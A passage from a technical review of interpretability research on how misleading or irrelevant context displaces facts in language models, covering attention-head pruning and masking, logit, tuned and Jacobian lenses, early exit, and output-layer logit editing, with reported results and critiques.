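Jin and colleagues studied groups of heads rather than single heads. By blocking attention from the last position in GPT-2 XL, they found that information about the question reaches that position first. In later layers, some heads, which they called memory heads, extract the remembered answer, while others, called context heads, extract the answer in the prompt. Their method, PH3, ranks all heads by path patching and switches off the small percentage that most hinder the desired kind of answer. They chose this percentage on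 a development set.

The researchers tested PH3 on eight models, from OPT-1.3B to LLaMA2-13B, using capitals the models knew. When a false sentence preceded the question, the models gave the remembered capital 49.7% of the time on average. Pruning raised this to 93.7%, so PH3 corrected at least 87% of the answers that had not followed memory. Instructing the models to rely on memory could backfire. In GPT-2 XL, the instruction lowered the share of remembered capitals from 59.2% to 12.5%.

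Pruning the heads identified with questions about capitals also helped on other questions, but less consistently. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of remembered answers rose from 18.8% to 73.7% for official languages and from 30.9% to 90.5% for continents. In GPT-2 XL, the share for continents rose only from 41.5% to 53.1%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how pruning affects the model's other abilities, which is a serious gap for a method that disables whole heads.

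Weakening context heads could also suppress correct answers, since these heads can carry those too. In another of their experiments, a true and a false sentence both preceded the question. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and the blocking tests suggested that it copied the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it.

### Entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind contextual entrainment, the tendency of any word in the prompt to become more likely as an answer. Using a learned mask, they found 36 such heads in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about capitals, or 3.5% of the model's heads. A typical prompt put "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" before a question about the capital of Nigeria. Berlin and Moscow ranked second and fourth among the possible next tokens for that prompt, and switching off the 36 heads moved them down to 53rd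 and 68th.

The averages over the capitals test set show where the change came from:

| Logit | Without distracting text | With distracting text | With distracting text, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the distracting token, whose logit falls by nearly five, while the correct token's rises by about half a point. The final margin between the two tokens is larger than it was without the distracting text, so normalised recovery is about 1.8. The heads clearly affect the distracting token, but the correct token ranked first in all three conditions, so this test contained no wrong answers to correct.

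Switching off the heads had little effect on other tasks. Arithmetic accuracy stayed at 100%, and accuracy in spelling correction and translation fell by no more than three percentage points when the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the three most likely tokens.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for the company behind a product. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, although they noticed some overlap between the sets. If they are right, a system that answers all kinds of questions would need a separate search for each relation and a way to tell which relation a question involves.

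Zheng and Shi tested this conclusion on 19 relations, again mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for the 80 most useful heads on each relation separately, on groups of similar relations and on a mixture of all of them. On average, a set found with one relation shared about 33 heads with the set from the mixture, compared with about six expected by chance. They also report that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixture appeared in at least one single-relation set. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of them.

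Switching the heads off gives better evidence. Zheng and Shi ranked heads by how often the separate searches had selected them. Switching off the 80 heads selected most often gave an average normalised recovery of 1.350, close to the 1.464 from the mixture, while switching off 80 rarely selected heads gave only 0.082. The shared effect needs many heads, since recovery was only 0.207 with the top 20 from the mixture.

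Each set of heads still worked best on the relation used to find it, slightly better than average on similar relations and slightly worse than average on dissimilar ones. To separate these effects, Zheng and Shi switched off different groups of heads and fitted a simple additive model. Switching off the shared group improved the margin by about 2.9, while the groups specific to a family of relations or to a single relation added about 1.0 and 1.2 respectively. The heads that Niu and colleagues found therefore probably include some that help with many kinds of fact and some that help with only one.

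With the mixed set switched off, the model also completed ordinary facts almost as well as before, whereas switching off sets from a single relation did more damage on average. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search limited to capitals also picks up heads that help the model recall capitals, and that searching across many relations filters these out. The small side effects that Niu and colleagues found need not contradict this, since they switched off 36 heads for capitals and Zheng and Shi switched off 80.

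Zheng and Shi repeated the main experiments with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. All their distracting sentences are true, so the results do not show how well weakening a common set of heads would work against a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London".

### Masking attention to irrelevant text

Kukreja and colleagues found that even text that suggests no answer, such as "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", can reduce the correct token's logit. In their running example, a longer sentence about computers lowered Berlin's logit by 2.3, almost as much as the 2.6 caused by the false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich".

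They looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and, at the same time, supported the correct answer less than they did without it:

score = average of [attention to the added text × fall in the head's direct contribution to the correct token]

A head whose contribution rises scores zero for that prompt. Kukreja and colleagues call the high-scoring heads intrusion heads. Splitting these heads' outputs into P and U showed that the added text promoted words related to itself but, on average, had almost no direct effect on the correct token. The correct token lost support because the heads contributed less from the question. Masking is therefore a better choice than deleting the heads, which would remove the remaining support.

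None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads were among the entrainment heads used for comparison. Promoting an intruding word and losing support for the right one may therefore involve largely different heads, so an intervention aimed at one problem may not fix the other.

For each of four base models with about seven or eight billion parameters, the researchers used simple tasks to select around ten intrusion heads, leaving out heads that also retrieved useful information. They then masked the selected heads' attention to the context in four harder tasks. Two tasks used school mathematics problems with irrelevant additions, one used questions that require combining Wikipedia passages, and one used questions about medical abstracts. The mask recovered 48.5% to 63.3% of the accuracy lost to the distracting material, with an average of 56.9%. At that average, accuracy that had fallen from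 60% to 40% would rise back to about 51%.

Expanding the mask to 20 heads, including some that also retrieved useful information, reduced average recovery to 30.5%. Kukreja and colleagues report that the smaller mask largely preserved the benefit of helpful context in their tests on simple facts, but they do not claim it always will.

A broader intervention had a much larger downside. The researchers replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle layers, at the last position only, with outputs from a run without the added text. This restored 41% to 90% of the correct token's lost logit, but when the added text was helpful, it removed 45% to 87% of the benefit. The method is also impractical, because anyone who can run the model without the added text could take the answer from that run. The same objection applies to their most effective test, which replaced the whole residual stream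 at the last position in one layer and recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. That test does show how much of the damage passes through this position.

The ten-head mask avoids this problem because it needs no clean run. However, applying it requires knowing which positions hold the context, and it cannot distinguish relevant context from irrelevant context. More importantly, the added material in these experiments was irrelevant, not false, and in the mathematics and reading tasks the correct answer also depended on information elsewhere in the prompt. The 57% therefore measures recovery from distraction, and the results could differ for a false statement about the fact in question.

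### Heads that change role

PH3 relies on a head having the same function across prompts. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) argues that many influential heads carry both remembered and contextual information, and that the balance depends on the prompt. The paper compares a single false sentence with a longer passage that elaborates the same claim.

In Gemma-2B, switching off one head raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points after a single sentence but lowered it by 17 points after a passage. Two of the four heads with the largest effects on the single-sentence prompts reversed in this way. A researcher who classified those two heads using short prompts would make the wrong change on long ones.

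Switching off too many heads can also undo part of the gain. After a false passage, Gemma-2B gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised it to 0.12, and switching off several of the best raised it to 0.24. With about ten heads off, the probability fell back to 0.14, although each of them had helped on its own.

Li and colleagues explain this with a model small enough to analyse mathematically. It has two layers with one head each, and the later head can either copy or recall. On the Polish prompt, the earlier head helps the later one find "London" and copy it, so both look like context heads. Switching off the earlier head makes the later one attend to "Poland" and output "Warsaw" instead. Switching off both heads removes "Warsaw" as well.

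Their method, *JuICE* (short for Just Run Twice), avoids this by keeping a record of what the heads did before anything changed. It first measures how the remembered answer's probability responds when each head is strengthened or weakened, using only four examples. It keeps heads whose adjustment does no harm on any type of prompt, with or without false text, and selects the best few, for example five. For a new question, the model then runs twice. The first run is normal, and the method saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run, each selected head contributes

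new output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run

The factor β is negative for heads that JuICE weakens and positive for heads it strengthens. In the small model, the saved output of the later head points towards "London". JuICE subtracts this output in the second run, when the head has already switched to "Warsaw", so the subtraction removes the copying and keeps the recall. Li and colleagues proved this advantage only for their simplified model. Like activation steering, JuICE adds vectors to hidden states, but it takes them from the current prompt rather than from an average over other examples.

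They selected the heads using only facts about capitals, then tested six kinds of fact, from capitals to company founders. The figures below are average percentages of correct answers. The one-run version uses the same approach without saved outputs, and the PH3 results use 200 examples to find the heads.

| Model and method | No added text | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
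| Gemma-2B, unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2B, told to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2B, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2B, one-run version | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2B, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, unchanged | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, told to use memory | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, one-run version | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
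| Llama-2-7B, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE brings both models close to the accuracy they have with no added text, even after a passage that had left them with almost no correct answers. Many of the remaining errors are on facts the models don't know. Gemma-2B could name only 47.0% of company founders without a misleading prompt, and with JuICE it named 43.2% after a false passage. In Llama-2-7B, JuICE and PH3 are nearly equal after a single false sentence, but JuICE is far more accurate after a passage. In Gemma-2B, PH3 also lowered accuracy on book authors from 73.0% to 33.3% when there was no misleading text.

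The comparison slightly favors JuICE because, although four examples are enough to select its heads, the researchers used a validation set to choose the scaling factors. The second run also adds computation.

The larger limitation is that the added text in these tests was always wrong. The questions in the first column have no added text, so they test only recall. Li and colleagues can also reverse the method, but the user has to choose the direction. Reversing it raised Gemma-2B's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% on five datasets where the right answer follows the prompt.

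## Reading the answer from an earlier layer

A misled model might favour "Warsaw" halfway through its layers and switch to "London" only near the end. The correct answer could then be read from a layer before the switch, without finding the attention heads that cause it. Researchers have had some success with this in text classification, but it looks less promising for memorised facts, since the correct answer often seems to become readable only in the last few layers.

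### Three lenses

A lens turns a hidden state from the middle of the network into a probability for every token. Write h_ℓ for the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm for the final normalisation step, W_U for the unembedding matrix and softmax for the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own readout to the intermediate state:

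logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens gives the model's actual output when applied after the last layer. When applied after an earlier layer, it gives the output the model would produce if all the later layers added nothing to the residual stream. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to compare the scores of the two capitals layer by layer.

The logit lens works only if the middle layers store a token along the same direction as the last layer. Suppose hidden states had just two dimensions, with the unembedding vector (1, 0) for "London" and (0, 1) for "Warsaw". A middle layer might store "Warsaw" in the first dimension, and later layers might move it to the second. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens would give the middle-layer state (4, 1) a score of 4 for "London" and 1 for "Warsaw", although the model would go on to output "Warsaw". Swapping the two dimensions before the readout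 would correct the scores.

Real models have this problem to different degrees. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises what Belrose and colleagues found in 2023: the logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the input, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens: softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

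Researchers fit the tuned lens's matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ to predict the model's final output as closely as possible, which is a drawback for studying misled models. If some pattern in the middle layers usually leads to "London" at the end, the lens can learn to output "London" for that pattern before the model has worked out an answer. On problems with intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, the lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer.

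Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the fitted correction with one computed from the model's own layers. A small change to h_ℓ at position t shifts the final hidden state at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these shifts to a first approximation. The *Jacobian lens* averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

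J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens: softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The Jacobian lens also gives each token its own direction in every layer, called the *J-lens vector*. Researchers can remove this vector from a hidden state or swap it for another token's.

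Since the average includes later positions, a high score for "Warsaw" means that the state tends to make the model say "Warsaw" at some point, not necessarily next. For this reason, *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against treating the scores as a next-token prediction. The lens could therefore give "Warsaw" a high score when a misled model is about to answer "London". The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly reflects the next token. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), puts the most informative range at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

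*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging favours directions with similar effects in all contexts and suppresses those whose effects depend on the context. A false sentence about Poland has its effect in one particular context, so the lens may miss part of its influence. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), averaging over all positions also adds noise from the unimportant ones. Like the other two lenses, the Jacobian lens scores single tokens, not whole answers.

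### Overthinking

The idea of reading a misled model's answer from an earlier layer comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They tested 11 models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 text classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples, whose labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way. In the second case, every positive sentence might be labeled "negative" and every negative sentence "positive".

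They scored the answers with *calibrated accuracy*, which corrects for a model's general preference for certain labels. In a two-label task, a label counts as chosen when its probability is above its own median across the dataset. With 40 examples, wrong labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, by 28 percentage points. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and prompts with half the labels wrong lowered it by 12.

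Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens after every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. At what they call the *critical layers*, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with incorrect ones, so a model given incorrect examples did better when stopped partway. They call this *overthinking*, a term from earlier work on neural networks. GPT-J's critical point came between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets, and its predictions after layer 16 were more accurate than its final ones on all but one dataset. In Llama-2-7B, predictions after layer 19 were more accurate than the final ones on all 14 datasets.

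To find out which late-layer components lower accuracy, they set the outputs of entire late layers, only their attention heads, or only their MLPs to zero. Zeroing the entire layers is the same as using the logit lens. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in percent.

| | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, full model | 42.0 | 37.4 | 45.2 |
| Wrong labels, no late layers | 44.6 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
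| Wrong labels, no late heads | 46.1 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| Wrong labels, no late MLPs | 42.9 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Correct labels, full model | 54.2 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| Correct labels, no late layers | 53.7 | 64.0 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, stopping early regains about 37% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels and lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points when the labels are correct. Almost all of the gain comes from removing attention heads. The other two models gain much less, and GPT-NeoX's improvement of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard errors of about 1.5.

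Some of the late heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input, and then promote those labels. Halawi and colleagues call them *false induction heads*, since they copy a pattern as induction heads do, but match on the class of an example instead of its exact wording. They scored each head by

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

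They computed the scores on a toy dataset that sorts words into plants, sports and animals, then switched off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and incorrect examples, with little loss when the examples were correct. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The heads were chosen using a dataset unrelated to the tests, which makes the result encouraging. When half the labels were wrong instead of all of them, switching off the heads closed only about 15% of the gap on average.

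Consistently swapped labels could also be a new code that the user wants the model to follow. To check whether the models treated them that way, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset. With these labels, stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy. In the original experiment, the middle layers therefore seem to reflect what the words "positive" and "negative" mean.

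The experiment still differs from the Polish prompt, because a model can judge a sentence's tone from the sentence itself but has to retrieve Warsaw from its parameters. Halawi and colleagues also compared only the possible labels with each other, so the correct label could score highest among them even if many other tokens were more likely to come next. Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to misleading text.

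### Stopping when the model is confident

Halawi and colleagues stopped each model at a fixed layer. *Early exit* can instead choose the layer separately for each question. After every layer, a lens gives the probability of each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence at that layer. The model outputs the leading answer at the first layer where

highest probability among the possible answers ≥ λ

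The threshold λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the Polish prompt gives these probabilities, which are invented:

| Layer | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 26 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 32 (last) | 0.07 | 0.93 |

With λ = 0.8, the model stops at layer 20 and outputs "Warsaw". With λ = 0.9, it runs to the last layer and outputs "London". With λ = 0.95, no layer is confident enough, so ordinary early exit uses the last layer's answer, "London".

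*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) changes this last step. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system discards the context and outputs the model's answer to the question alone. In the example, λ = 0.95 would then give "Warsaw" again, provided the model answers correctly without the context. Raising the threshold can therefore make a correct answer wrong and then correct again. Consistent with this, Wynn and colleagues found that the error rate does not rise or fall steadily with λ.

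They choose λ with a statistical procedure that limits how much the context can hurt. For each question in a calibration set with known answers, they compare the early-exit system, which sees the context, with the full model, which does not:

loss = error with context and early exit − error without context

If an error counts as 1, the loss is 1 when the context spoils a correct answer, −1 when it fixes a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The average loss is the *risk*. The user sets a tolerance ε and a small failure probability δ, and the procedure selects a threshold for which

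probability that the risk is at most ε ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.05, accuracy on new questions should be at most five percentage points below the accuracy without context. This holds only if the new questions and contexts come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

The guarantee covers only the average over all prompts, which seriously limits its use for recovering misled answers. If half the prompts are helpful and raise accuracy by 15 points, while the other half are misleading and lower it by 20, the risk is 0.025, which meets the target of 0.05 despite the large loss on misleading prompts. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that they have no separate guarantee for harmful context. An older version of the procedure replaces negative losses with zero, so gains on helpful prompts cannot offset the harm. This version is more cautious, but in their tests it too could exceed the limit when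 measured on harmful prompts alone.

The classification tests used eight tasks and four Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters. Two of the models had extra training to make their middle layers more readable. The average risk stayed within the chosen limit in every model and task, regardless of the mixture of correct and incorrect examples. On many of the tasks, some thresholds kept at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct examples and still beat the full model when the examples were incorrect. On the other tasks, no threshold did both, so users would have to choose between protection from incorrect examples and the accuracy gained from correct ones.

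Wynn and colleagues allowed no exits in the first half of the layers because the models were often confident in wrong answers there. Confidence at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and the layer chosen as the point to start trusting it may not suit other tasks.

Wynn and colleagues also tested short open-ended answers on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with T5-Large, an older model. Half the passages contained the answer, and the others contained a plausible wrong one. The system discarded the passage for 0.9% of questions with helpful passages and 3.0% of those with misleading ones, leaving the other 97% of misleading cases to early exit. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without context was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. SQuAD has no reference answers for the misleading cases, so they scored those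 cases against answers generated by GPT-5.

Once the threshold is set, the method doesn't require the correct answer. It does require identifying which part of the prompt is context, as does rerunning the question without the context. The advantage over always rerunning is that the system can still benefit from helpful context.

### Late emergence

In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) questions whether the correct answer is available in earlier layers at all. Gao applied the logit lens to models from five families on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For each question, Gao looked for the first layer at which the first token of the correct answer ranked among the ten most likely tokens. The share of questions for which this never happened at any intermediate layer ranged from 26.8% for Mistral-7B to 93.4% for Pythia-6.9B. Gao calls this pattern *late crystallization*.

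The result depends on the rank cutoff. Before the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of correct first tokens never entered the top ten, 64.7% never entered the top 100, and none ranked first. Taken at face value, the last figure means an early exit choosing from the whole vocabulary would never have output the correct first token.

Gao's control experiment suggests how this finding can be reconciled with the evidence for overthinking, which it seems to contradict. On a sentiment classification task, the correct label failed to reach the top ten early in only 0.5% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% for Mistral-7B. The difference between tasks was less clear for Llama-3.1-8B, where the failure rate was 49.5% for sentiment and 70.4% for facts. Halawi and colleagues used tasks like sentiment classification. Their measure was also easier to satisfy because it only compared the labels with each other,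 so a label ranked 500th in the vocabulary would be chosen if the other label ranked 900th.

Gao's figures probably overstate how late known facts appear. The count includes every question on which the correct token stays out of the top ten before the last layer, even if it never gets there. Qwen2.5-7B preferred the correct answer to the listed wrong ones on only 22% of the questions, so many of these answers may not have "crystallized" at all. By the same count, Pythia and Gemma scored 100% on the sentiment task, but Gao excluded them from that comparison because they couldn't do the task. TruthfulQA answers are also often whole sentences, which can begin with an uninformative word like "The".

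A faulty lens could produce the same pattern, so Gao repeated the test with a tuned lens and found 85.7% instead of 85.9%. The two lenses placed the answer's first appearance at the same layer for 74.9% of the questions. This is weak evidence that the same answers appear late under both lenses, because two lenses that each marked 86% of the questions as late at random would agree on about 74% of them.

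Gao's prompts contained no misleading text, so the study does not show what happens to a fact when a false sentence displaces it. Its main results come from base models. In a small test of the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of late answers fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. Answers might therefore be easier to read from earlier layers in assistants than in the base models used in most of these experiments.

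### Late correction

The late layers can also correct a mistake that the middle layers make. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) built 278 pairs of short contexts with the same two candidate answers. The contexts in a pair differ only in a detail that reverses the answer, such as a negation. Deng computed the margin between the candidates after each layer and subtracted one context's margin from the other's. This cancels any general preference for one candidate and leaves only the effect of the detail.

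The models got at least 97% of the pairs right at the output, but their middle layers often favoured the wrong answer, which Deng calls a *wrong-dip*. Deng checked that this was not an artefact of the lens by copying middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, and the copied states made the model produce the wrong word.

The check also showed that a lens can give badly wrong results. The logit lens gave a dip of 0.72 for Llama-3-8B, while the copying test gave only 0.023. Someone using the logit lens alone might conclude that Llama needs its late layers to correct an error that is mostly absent. A tuned lens understated the dip when it was fitted on similar examples, but the dip returned when Deng fitted the lens on general text.

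Deng then weakened the last 15% of the layers. Reducing their contribution to zero gives the readout the residual stream as it was after 85% of the layers, as in an early exit. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the negation-type pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but the new errors were concentrated in pairs where the middle layers had favored the wrong answer. Among the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11.0% of answers changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On a second set of pairs, testing who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

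An early exit can therefore do little harm on average and still fail often on questions that depend on a negation or on the roles of two people. This matters for context hijacking by negated sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago". If the model handles "not" in its late layers, stopping before them could make the problem worse. Deng did not test such prompts, and all the answers in these experiments depended on the context rather than on stored facts.

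The need for late correction also varies between models. Instruction tuning made the dip larger in Qwen2.5 models with at least three billion parameters but slightly smaller in Llama-3-8B. An exit layer that is safe for one model may be too early for another, even if their final answers are equally accurate.

### When an early reading can help

For the Polish prompt, reading the answer early requires a layer where the model has recalled "Warsaw" but not yet copied "London". There may often be few such layers or none, because the memory heads and context heads that Jin and colleagues identified both act in later layers. In Fouilhé and colleagues' models, the two capitals' scores also separate late, which suggests the same problem. Stopping before the context heads copy "London" may therefore mean stopping before the memory heads have finished recalling "Warsaw".

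For some of the errors examined in *CoRect* and by Davide and Collovà, the researchers could read the correct token from an earlier layer, but they found it by searching the layers for an answer they already knew. A method that isn't given the answer will sometimes choose a layer where a different wrong answer ranks highest.

Reading the answer from an earlier layer is easier when there is a short list of possible answers, because the correct one only has to score higher than the others on the list. The method therefore suits classification and multiple-choice questions better than open-ended ones. Layer-contrast decoding compares an early layer's prediction with the final prediction instead of replacing the final one, so it does not require the correct answer to rank first at the early layer.

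Neither Halawi and colleagues nor Wynn and colleagues limited their tests to cases where the prompt misled the model, so their results do not show how many of the displaced facts can be recovered from an earlier layer. A direct test would need such cases, as well as prompts with negations, where stopping at an earlier layer could make correct answers wrong.

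## Raising the correct answer at the output layer

The readout turns a misled model's final state into a score for every token, and "London" scores higher than "Warsaw". Researchers can edit this state to raise the score of "Warsaw" above that of "London" without first finding the heads or layers behind the error, but they must already know the correct token. On ordinary factual questions, such an edit usually ranks the correct first token highest, but the model then gives the full correct answer only about a third of the time.

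### Projection and length

A token's logit is u(t) · h, the product of its unembedding vector and the final state. Write |u(t)| for the length of that vector and û(t) for the vector rescaled to length 1. Then:

π(t) = û(t) · h

logit(t) = |u(t)| × π(t)

The first quantity is the *projection* of the final state on the token's direction, which is how far the state extends in that direction. The length of a token's vector is the same for every prompt, so the token's logit can change only through its projection. Lengths differ between tokens, so a projection of 10 gives a logit of 12 if the token's vector has length 1.2, and 10 if it has length 1.

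In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson set the correct token's projection to a target value T. Write a for the correct token and b for the token that would otherwise win. The projection has to change by T − π(a), so they add that much of the correct token's direction to the state:

h′ = h + (T − π(a)) û(a)

The correct token's new logit is exactly T|u(a)|. The other token's logit usually changes too, because the two directions overlap:

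new logit(b) = logit(b) + (T − π(a)) × (û(a) · u(b))

Subtracting one from the other gives the *excess*:

e = new logit(b) − T|u(a)|

If e is positive, the old winner still leads after the edit. Every term is known beforehand, so researchers can calculate e without running the edit.

Suppose Warsaw has a logit of 11 and London 13, their vectors both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.4. Each unit added to Warsaw's logit then adds 0.4 to London's.

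| Target T | Warsaw | London | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (no edit) | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| 14 | 14 | 14.2 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 15 | 14.6 | −0.4 |

At T = 14, Warsaw's score is above London's original score but still below London's new score of 14.2. Each unit added to Warsaw's score narrows the gap by only 0.6, so closing the original gap of 2 takes about 3.3 units, and T must be above about 14.3.

Even with a negative excess, the edit can fail because a third token may score higher than the correct answer. If "Kraków" starts at 12 and has a cosine of 0.8 with "Warsaw", the edit to T = 15 raises "Kraków" to 15.2, and the model outputs "Kraków".

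These equations hold only if the edit comes after the final normalisation step. An earlier version of the study by Ruscio and Thompson applied that step twice by mistake, and the top token in its reconstructed scores matched the model's real top token in only 16% to 88% of checks, depending on the model. With the corrected code, the two match in 96% to 100% of checks. The earlier version also reported that raising the correct token almost never helped Qwen2.5-3B. The corrected experiment recovers 90.7% of that model's failures, but the prompts and the set of failures also changed.

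### Recovering the first token

Ruscio and Thompson asked eight main models 500 questions each from PopQA, a set of short factual questions about both famous and obscure subjects. Three worked examples preceded each question. The models came from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families and had between one and eight billion parameters. A question counted as a failure if the correct first token did not score highest among tokens containing a letter or digit. Each model had 358 to 426 failures.

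The researchers mainly set T to the median projection among questions that the same model had answered correctly, so the edit gives the correct token about as much support as it has in a typical correct answer. This choice matters because a large enough T would give almost any token the highest score. Depending on the model, the edit recovered 31.9% to 81.7% of first tokens with T at the 25th percentile of these projections, and 94.4% to 98.4% with T at the 75th.

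The table gives results at the median, as percentages of each model's failures. It includes five Qwen3 base models that Ruscio and Thompson added later.

| Model | Correct token raised | Competitor lowered | Positive excess | Full answer correct after raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9 | 7.3 | 15.1 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.0 | 4.3 | 16.1 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.0 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 33.7 |
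| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 92.2 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.7 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 90.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.3 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 33.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.0 | 1.2 | 50.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.9 | 1.9 | 42.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1 | 2.7 | 24.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2 | 5.9 | 26.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 37.1 |

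In the eight main models, raising the correct token recovered it in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, while a random edit of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Lowering the competitor to the level typical of successful answers recovered the correct token in only 2.6% to 7.6%, probably because another wrong token takes the competitor's place when the correct one has little support. Doing both recovered 1.0 to 7.9 percentage points more than raising the correct token alone.

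The excess test correctly predicted whether the model would recover in all but 14 of the 3,170 failures across the eight models. None of the 377 failures with a positive excess recovered, while all but 14 of the other 2,793 did. The first result follows from the algebra, whatever caused the errors. The second is more informative because it means that a third token rarely prevents recovery.

Raising the correct token worked less well in the smaller Qwen3 models. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the edit recovered the correct answer in only 47.0% of failures, and the original top token still ranked first in half of the failures. Larger Qwen3 models generally did better, but the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 4-billion-parameter one. The success rates from the main models may therefore not apply to other models of similar size.

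The prompts contained no misleading text, so these failures were ordinary recall errors. The main models gave a correct full answer to only 13.8% to 28.0% of the questions, so many failures probably involve facts the model never learned or stored only weakly. Because the edit is answer-informed, it can raise the correct token for those facts too. A recovery rate of 90% therefore does not mean the model knew 90% of the answers.

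The balance could also differ in a misled model. When Niu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the prompt, the logit of a word from that text rose a lot, while the correct token's logit hardly changed. If a false sentence has the same effect, lowering the false token's logit should help more than it did on PopQA, because the correct token may already rank second.

### Readable answers are not easier to recover

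Ruscio and Thompson tested whether a correct token that shows up in the middle layers can be recovered by slightly raising its score at the output layer. They searched the layers between 40% and 90% of the model's depth using three methods: the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, and a probe trained to pick out correct answers. They called a failure *readable* if the correct token's best score in these layers was higher than every decoy's. The decoys were the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

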